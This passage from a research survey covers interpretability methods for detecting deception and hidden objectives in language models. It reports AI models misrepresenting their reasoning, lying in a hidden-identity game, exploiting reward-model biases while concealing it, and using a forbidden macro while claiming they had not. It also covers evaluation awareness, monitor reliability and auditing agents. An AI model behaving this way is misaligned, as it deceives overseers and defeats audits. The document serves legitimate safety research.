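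Two of the cases bear directly on deception. In one, the researchers asked Haiku for help with a calculation that involved the cosine of 23423, which it could not compute, and told it that they had got 4 as the final answer. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, apparently as a step in its working. The graph showed that it had taken the 4 from the prompt and divided by 5, because its next step would be to multiply by 5. Haiku's written reasoning therefore misrepresented how it reached the number. But Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about this before they looked at the graph, and they note that an auditor would often have none. The graph also couldn't show why the model used the hint.

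The other case was a model organism with a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for it, with 10 million features. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions without the dialogue formatting. After writing a poem, the model tended to add an unrequested verse about it. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the tool can describe the mechanism of a hidden goal, but weaker evidence that it can discover such a goal, because the researchers already knew the goal.

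The failures follow from how the graphs work. Freezing attention makes the arithmetic possible but removes any explanation of why the model attended to particular tokens. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph shows little more than that Haiku answered "B" because B was the correct option, without showing how it identified the correct option. In another case, the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had made the model refuse. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. A model may conceal something by suppressing a feature that would otherwise have been active, and an auditor would have to guess which feature to add to the graph.

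### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

It is easier to test whether SAEs help detect something already specified. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this in 2025 on harmful intent, meaning whether a user is asking for help to do harm. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less able to learn quirks of its training data than one that can use every entry in the activation.

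The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak (a trick to get past a model's safeguards) that the probes had not seen in training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used around 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

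The SAE itself lost some of the information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations *ĥ* instead of the originals, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the retrained SAEs. In the toy example, the lost part was (0.08, −0.06), and such leftovers may be important. These probes were tested on harmful intent rather than deception, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that Apollo Research found the same ranking when comparing SAE probes with linear probes for deceptive behaviour.

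Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. They also tested conditions in which meaningful features ought to help most, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar test data. In their main test, which simulated a researcher's choice of tool, they used validation data to pick the best of several standard methods, then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the final choice performed better on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference. For wrong labels and unfamiliar data, they compared the methods head to head, and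 ordinary logistic regression outperformed SAE probes on average in both cases.

A readable label can mislead by describing a broader concept than the feature detects. One feature appeared to represent mentions of living rooms, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French words at all.

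Kantamneni and colleagues also found a possible explanation for an earlier result favouring SAEs. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text. On 60 of the tasks, this technique raised the share on which SAEs beat a standard probe from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the standard probe saw only the last token. When the ordinary methods could combine tokens too, the SAEs' share of wins dropped to 8.7%. Performance tended to rise with newer SAE designs, but the trend across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 was too small to be statistically significant.

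SAEs were more useful for finding faults in data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. But in both studies, simpler methods seemed able to find similar faults. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the grammar dataset's label errors with logistic regression, and they found a punctuation quirk in another dataset by looking at which internet text scored highest on an ordinary probe.

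### Labelled deception features

An auditor might search a published dictionary for features with labels such as "deception" instead of using a probe. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hidden-identity game based on *Secret Hitler*. The researchers wrote a transcript of the earlier rounds and had the model take over when the other players demand to know which side it is on. The model can admit to being the secret leader and probably lose, or lie and probably win. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

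With Gemma, they checked whether features with relevant labels were active during the lies. "Deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and two features for political and media falsehoods were inactive in most cases. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. With Llama 3.3 70B, they tried steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a feature to change the model's behaviour. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, and none of them stopped the lies. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the slugs' leader kept claiming to be a snail. Steering could control a topic, however, since suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

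In the same paper, DeLeeuw and colleagues found a more promising signal when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 versions of an insider trading scenario and compared SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups separated clearly in plots that place similar activations close together, and the result looked similar for a smaller and a larger model.

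This result is easy to overread. Making an illegal trade is not a lie, and the features that differed most had labels like "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the plots may have picked up only whether the model was trading. A visible gap in a plot is also not a detection rate, and the paper doesn't compare the SAE with a linear probe on the same activations. Some models played the game only twice, and a model that lies in a game that rewards lying may be playing a role, which is also a problem for deception probes. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Still, the findings are a good reason to be cautious about searching for features by label, because a feature can respond to text *about* deception without responding when the model deceives.

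### Google DeepMind's change of direction

After their 2025 results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They expected to keep using SAEs, especially to investigate puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected that a little more work would make models easy to read. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in the method. Their doubts extended to transcoders, on which attribution graphs depend.

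Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAEs to audit models, disagreed about what the experiments showed. He argued that they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few meaningful concepts. If that is false, even a perfect SAE might fail to beat a linear probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing results were only part of the reason for the change. Other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, known defects had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery.

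Marks also described a case where probes are a poor substitute for SAEs. Sometimes no available data separates the thought an auditor cares about from an innocent one, so a probe has no examples from which to learn the difference. For example, a model that tells people what it believes to be correct may give the same answers as one that tells them what they already believe. With an SAE, a person could read the features behind the answers and rule out the suspicious ones. This is close to the labelling problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised for deception detectors, and it is the best argument that deception research needs a tool like this. The evidence is thin so far. Marks had demonstrated the approach by removing gender bias from a classifier of people's occupations, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Another commenter doubted that the problem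 would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

By the summer of 2026, DeepMind's interpretability researchers had moved most of their effort away from SAEs. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe an approach that starts from a practical safety problem and measures progress on it directly. This approach produced the misuse probes for Gemini and model forensics, which investigates whether suspicious behaviour had a malign cause. In one investigation, apparent attempts at self-preservation turned out to result from ambiguous instructions. The team still released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for outside researchers. DeepMind kept studying deception and related problems after it had largely stopped trying to improve SAEs, which suggests that much of this work doesn't require them.

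### The argument that neurons are already legible

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed too muddled to read directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for this was misread. He helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took it as a sign of superposition, the packing together of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. After he made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were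 easy to interpret, up from almost none.

For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most apparent mixtures of roles to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role spreads to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts that activate this neuron would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know its history.

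Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations are included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, makes a more measurable case. It finds that few neurons matter at any moment, that short descriptions can capture what neurons do, and that these descriptions help to predict when a neuron will be active. In one Qwen model, keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer raised prediction loss by just 2.9%.

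Reactions to the essay were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes two sceptical ones. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought the underlying problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the mechanisms in the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

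The forum user inneratom-ai (2026) raised a more specific challenge in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeating the pruning test on 23 open models while holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Someone who wants to read every neuron that matters for a token therefore has more to read as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder has only on the order of a hundred active features per token, though it needs error nodes to stand in for what those features miss. Another forum user, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results hold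 for models with unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the work will transfer.

If Cammarata is right, deception researchers could give up SAEs and still search for unknown features. They would have no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error, and they could start on a new model as soon as they had access to it. They could also keep attribution graphs, since Ameisen and colleagues say the same procedure gives useful insights with plain neurons in place of transcoder features. But they would still need white-box access, a way to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, and software to trace the connections between them. These are all general-purpose tools, so giving up SAEs would change which tools deception detection depends on more than how much it depends on them.

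Interpretable neurons would not make deception easy to find, either. Even if each neuron had one clear function, deception could still be a pattern across thousands of them, which a linear probe can already detect. A detector built from a few interpretable neurons would have to outperform an ordinary probe on unfamiliar cases, which SAEs failed to do.

The consequences could be larger for capabilities. Training a dictionary for a frontier model is expensive enough to discourage casual use, and without that cost any engineer with access to the weights could inspect a model's mechanisms. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it. He could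 have been interested in safety, better models or both. Cammarata's work was a general study of neurons in image and language models, not a project to detect deception.

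## Labelling features and translating activations into text

A sparse autoencoder's features are numbered but not labelled. Before an auditor can make sense of a feature or a neuron, someone has to read the texts that activate it and write down what they have in common. No team can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers use language models to do it. More recently, some have trained language models to describe whole activations without first breaking them into features.

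### How a language model labels a feature

Most labelling still follows a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. They showed GPT-4 texts on which a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 was active, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be at each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Guessing token by token is slow and expensive.

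*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step pipeline that made the procedure cheap enough to use on SAEs.

1. They run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active.
2. They show Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. The active tokens are marked, with their strengths listed, and the model writes a label.
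3. They give a language model the label and a mixture of other excerpts, and test whether it can tell which ones activate the feature.

In the simplest version of the third step, called detection, the scoring model judges whether each excerpt fits the label. In fuzzing, it checks whether the right tokens are marked. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so comparing the two scores shows how the label is wrong. Two other methods measure how much the label helps a model predict the excerpt and how closely a small search model matches the label to the excerpt.

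Writing labels for a million features costs about $200 at Paulo and colleagues' prices, but checking the labels can cost far more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 features, for $5 for the labels and $45 for the scores. At that rate, about 9 cents a feature, labelling and scoring a dictionary of 30 million features, the largest size Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would cost around $2.8 million. The labels alone would cost $6,000 at Paulo and colleagues' prices. These prices depend heavily on which models do the work, but they give a developer a reason to leave many labels unchecked.

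### How a label misleads an auditor

Suppose a feature is active whenever one person hides something from another, and most strongly in spy novels. A test uses 50 excerpts that activate it and 50 that don't. Given the label "spies and double agents", the scoring model picks 20 excerpts, all correct, and misses the other 30. Given "people talking to each other", it picks all 50 correct excerpts and 40 wrong ones. The narrow label scores 70% and the vague one 60%, but an auditor who searches the dictionary's labels for "concealment" finds neither. If the feature became active while the audited model was writing a business report, an auditor who saw the narrow label might dismiss the activation as noise.

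Paulo and colleagues saw both failures and traced them to the choice of excerpts in the second step. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise but didn't cover the weaker ones, while labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths were sometimes too broad to mean anything.

A vague label is also worse than its test score suggests. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Among 10,000 ordinary excerpts, the vague label above would fit the one that activates the feature, but also about 8,000 that don't.

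Rare features may get no useful label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of each layer's features were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. A feature for hiding a failed test from a supervisor might hardly ever be active in web text, so its label would be based on a few odd examples.

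Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. One feature made Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a fifth scoring method, which strengthens the feature and checks whether the output fits the label. Auditors usually want to know about this kind of effect, and a label drawn from input texts is poor evidence of it. This may partly explain why steering with labelled deception features failed for DeLeeuw and colleagues.

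### Asking an oracle

An activation oracle needs no dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give a copy of the model extra training so that it accepts activations as part of its prompt, alongside a question in plain English. The prompt contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation under study, *v*, to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, *h*:

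*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so that activations from any layer have a consistent strength. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the oracle adds (0, 5) to *h* and continues with (3, 9).

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the model was following, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are existing classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions. The rest involve predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation, and they can be made from any text because they need no labels. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100, about as long as training a single-layer SAE for a model of similar size.

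Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on model organisms that keep secrets. Twenty of these each give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a model that secretly follows coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from modified models like these. But it matched or beat the best black-box method on only two of the three kinds of secret. That method had the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

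A correct answer from an oracle can be misleading too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers as any reader of that text would. Such an answer is not evidence of anything the model was concealing. Text inversion could explain many correct answers, but not the success with secret words, because the models learned those in training and the prompts didn't contain them.

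The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10% either way. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. An oracle asked whether a model is hiding something may likewise give a plausible yes even when the model isn't. Oracles are also of little help to an auditor who doesn't know what to ask.

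### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe an activation without needing a question about it. Its verbalizer turns the activation into several short passages of text, and its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An SAE does the same with a list of active features instead of English text.

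Both parts start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The researchers put the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, plus a final linear step. Training tries to minimise this loss:

*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, scaled to length one, *z* is the verbalizer's text, AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many activations and texts. To make the error *L* easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

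Training has two stages, because a plain copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. For the first stage, a warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. The warm start also biased the tool toward Opus 4.5's guesses about how models think, and the researchers did not study this bias carefully.

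In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. This stage uses rewards because the reconstruction error can't be passed back through the verbalizer's choice of words. The reconstructor can be trained directly on that error, using the same descriptions. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount of explained variance, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours.

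The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished NLAs by reordering the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

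The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA text indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, turned both versions of the text into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, Opus changed its rhyme as they predicted.

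### False details and false motives

NLA descriptions often contain wrong details, which researchers call confabulation. One description of a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

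An auditor can check a verbalizer's claims about the text by reading it, but has no such check on claims about what the model was thinking. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer a plausible motive from an activation that doesn't contain one.

One of the Anthropic cases shows how much the interpretation of NLA text depends on other evidence. Researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Some of the NLA text referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this by showing that Opus had computed 491 before it called the tool. An auditor who saw only the text that referred to deception could easily have concluded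 that Opus was lying.

In the second case, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a task that prohibited macros, a programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA text described this line as a way to mislead a grader. That reading is more convincing because the false statement is visible in the script.

### Testing for unspoken suspicion

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but the model might suspect a test without mentioning it there. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that the engineer planning to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning showed no suspicion, but the NLA text described the scenario as feeling constructed to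 manipulate it.

Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA readings changed accordingly. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found it in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

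The researchers first compared tests with real use. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts measured awareness at 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The researchers took their noise level from 50 transcripts of internal coding work, two of which counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 gives only a rough estimate, and small grading errors add up because a transcript counts as aware if the description of any one of 50 tokens is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be mistakenly counted as aware.

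In the second comparison, they used a steering vector to change how inclined the model was to think it was being tested. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added the vector to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. In the third, they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

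Together, these results make it likely that the NLA responds to something like suspicion. The steering result is the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed the activations themselves, whereas rewriting a question also changes the text that a verbalizer might reconstruct. But the percentages don't measure how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA reading was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand.

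Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe, or simply asking the model, might detect the same thing. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because a deceptive model could lie in reply, and because the question itself might make the model suspicious. Training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation well, so it may accurately report what the target model would lie about. This is a reasonable hope, but the awareness tests didn't involve a model trying to hide its suspicion.

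### Cheaper readings, and better models as better readers

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, needs less computation. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number later in a network changes when an earlier number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table per layer. Multiplying an activation by this table gives a list of words connected to what the model represents at that point.

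This takes one multiplication per activation, but it produces only unconnected words, and some positions make the average noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The result is still a single table per layer. In their preliminary tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

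Labelling pipelines, oracles and NLAs all contain a capable language model, unlike a probe or the lens. Deception research that relies on these tools therefore also depends on progress in capabilities. Paulo and colleagues left features that depend on long passages for later work, partly because describing them would take a much more powerful and expensive model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 needed Opus 4.5 to write its summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its claims and a copy of Opus 4.6 to read the activations. Its descriptions were more informative than those from the NLAs for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, even though it explained less of the variance. The three NLAs had different training budgets, so this is only weak evidence that stronger models are better at reading activations.

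Better models are also harder to read in other ways. A larger model takes more compute to copy and train, and a stronger verbalizer could make more convincing mistakes. Some information may be impossible for any verbalizer to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which other tools can detect but a model may be unable to put into words. An NLA trained on one version of a model does seem to work on differently trained versions, which saves some of the work of training a new one.

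### Anthropic's change of priorities

By the end of 2026, these tools had changed the goals of Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully reverse engineer models. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and translating activations into text was working better.

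Lindsey also gives two reasons that concern the models themselves. First, their written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same week, similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Second, models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

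Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on the tools that turn activations into text. But Lindsey reports that they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence, which fits the evidence on confabulation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's similar shift to practical safety problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### A general tool with a safety purpose

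Tools that translate activations into text are general-purpose. An NLA learns mostly from ordinary text and is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, whatever the subject. The same NLA that revealed a model's suspicion that it was being tested also revealed a planned rhyme, and it led Anthropic to faulty training data. The blackmail scenario, the grader for evaluation awareness and the model organisms are specific to deception research. One of those model organisms had a hidden objective, which auditing agents found more often with an NLA than without one.

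An NLA describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it, how layers combine information or which algorithm the model used. These limits affect developers as well as auditors, and the tool therefore seems more useful for working out why a model misbehaves than for designing a better network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope to extend the approach to models that answer any question about activations and can produce a probe or a steering vector from a written description. Deception researchers could then avoid searching for labelled examples, and others could build probes or adjust models for other purposes.

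NLAs fit the objection from shared tools much better than linear probes do, because safety researchers built NLAs as a new general tool and made them public. Anthropic released the training code and finished NLAs for several open models. But Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of models at about the same time, and two others had proposed something similar in 2023. So someone would probably have built an NLA without Anthropic's audits, but perhaps not one for a frontier model.

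## What hidden-objective audits gain from each tool

A tool can produce striking readings without changing the outcome of an audit. To measure directly what a tool adds, researchers use auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and another investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. They give the tool to some auditors, withhold it from others and compare how often they find the flaw.

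### A model that tries to please its grader

Much of the evidence comes from the model organism that exploits biases in reward models and from its later versions. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created it for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and Lindsey and colleagues studied it with attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and describe two stages of training.

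1. The model learned from text that included synthetic documents about a research paper that doesn't exist. The paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford, listed 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

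The other five preferences showed whether the model had learned a general aim or just 47 habits. It acted on preferences that its training had never rewarded, which suggests a general aim. To win the game, an auditor who notices chocolate in an odd place therefore has to find out why it is there.

Four teams tried to find the model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and between them they used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

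The winners had both the model's weights and its training data, which included documents describing the flaw, so a team could win by finding and reading those documents. The result seems to favour white-box access, but four teams are too few to tell whether the winners succeeded because of the weights or the documents.

Marks and colleagues then tried eight auditing techniques on the model, this time already knowing its hidden objective. One technique, which later audits adopted, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and requires no access to the model's internals. Because the model learned to conceal its objective when speaking as the assistant, it may reveal it when writing as someone else. As with the attribution graphs of this model, knowing the objective in advance makes the study weaker evidence that the techniques can uncover an unknown one.

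### Agents that can repeat an audit

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) therefore used language-model agents as auditors. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point any number of times, with or without a given tool.

The researchers' investigator agent could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by talking to the model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one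 success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Since the researchers ran many agents, combining the findings probably lost some correct ones.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning, were key to winning. But while agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, they failed with one whose training text left out the planted documents.

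Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE may work here as a complicated way of searching for incriminating data. An SAE learns a clear feature for a concept only if the concept appears often enough in its training text. If that text includes the planted documents, an auditor can use a feature for reward-model bias to find them. An auditor who has the training data could also find them with an ordinary search engine, without a dictionary of millions of features.

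The agents may also succeed less often on an unfamiliar model, because Bricken and colleagues developed and tested them on the same game.

### An audit without the training data

In their own version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could win without seeing the planted documents. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that contained none of these documents. They then gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of these tools, along with conversation. The agent could search all the training data in some runs, only the pretraining text in others, and nothing in the rest. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game.

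An agent's report won if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with an extended version of the rubric from the earlier agent study. The researchers added a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rubric undervalued. They adjusted the grader until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports, then left it unchanged. The clause is reasonable, since an agent without training data has little other evidence to offer, but it favours the NLA, which the same researchers built.

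Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions identified the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases". The NLA also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

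When agents could search only the pretraining text, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. These agents did better than agents that could search all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the misalignment came from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately. The NLA may therefore have helped agents with full data partly by making up for a poor search strategy, which better instructions could also have fixed.

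The researchers chose a layer for the NLA using knowledge that an auditor would lack with an unfamiliar model. They trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use might have to train NLAs on several. Access to an NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

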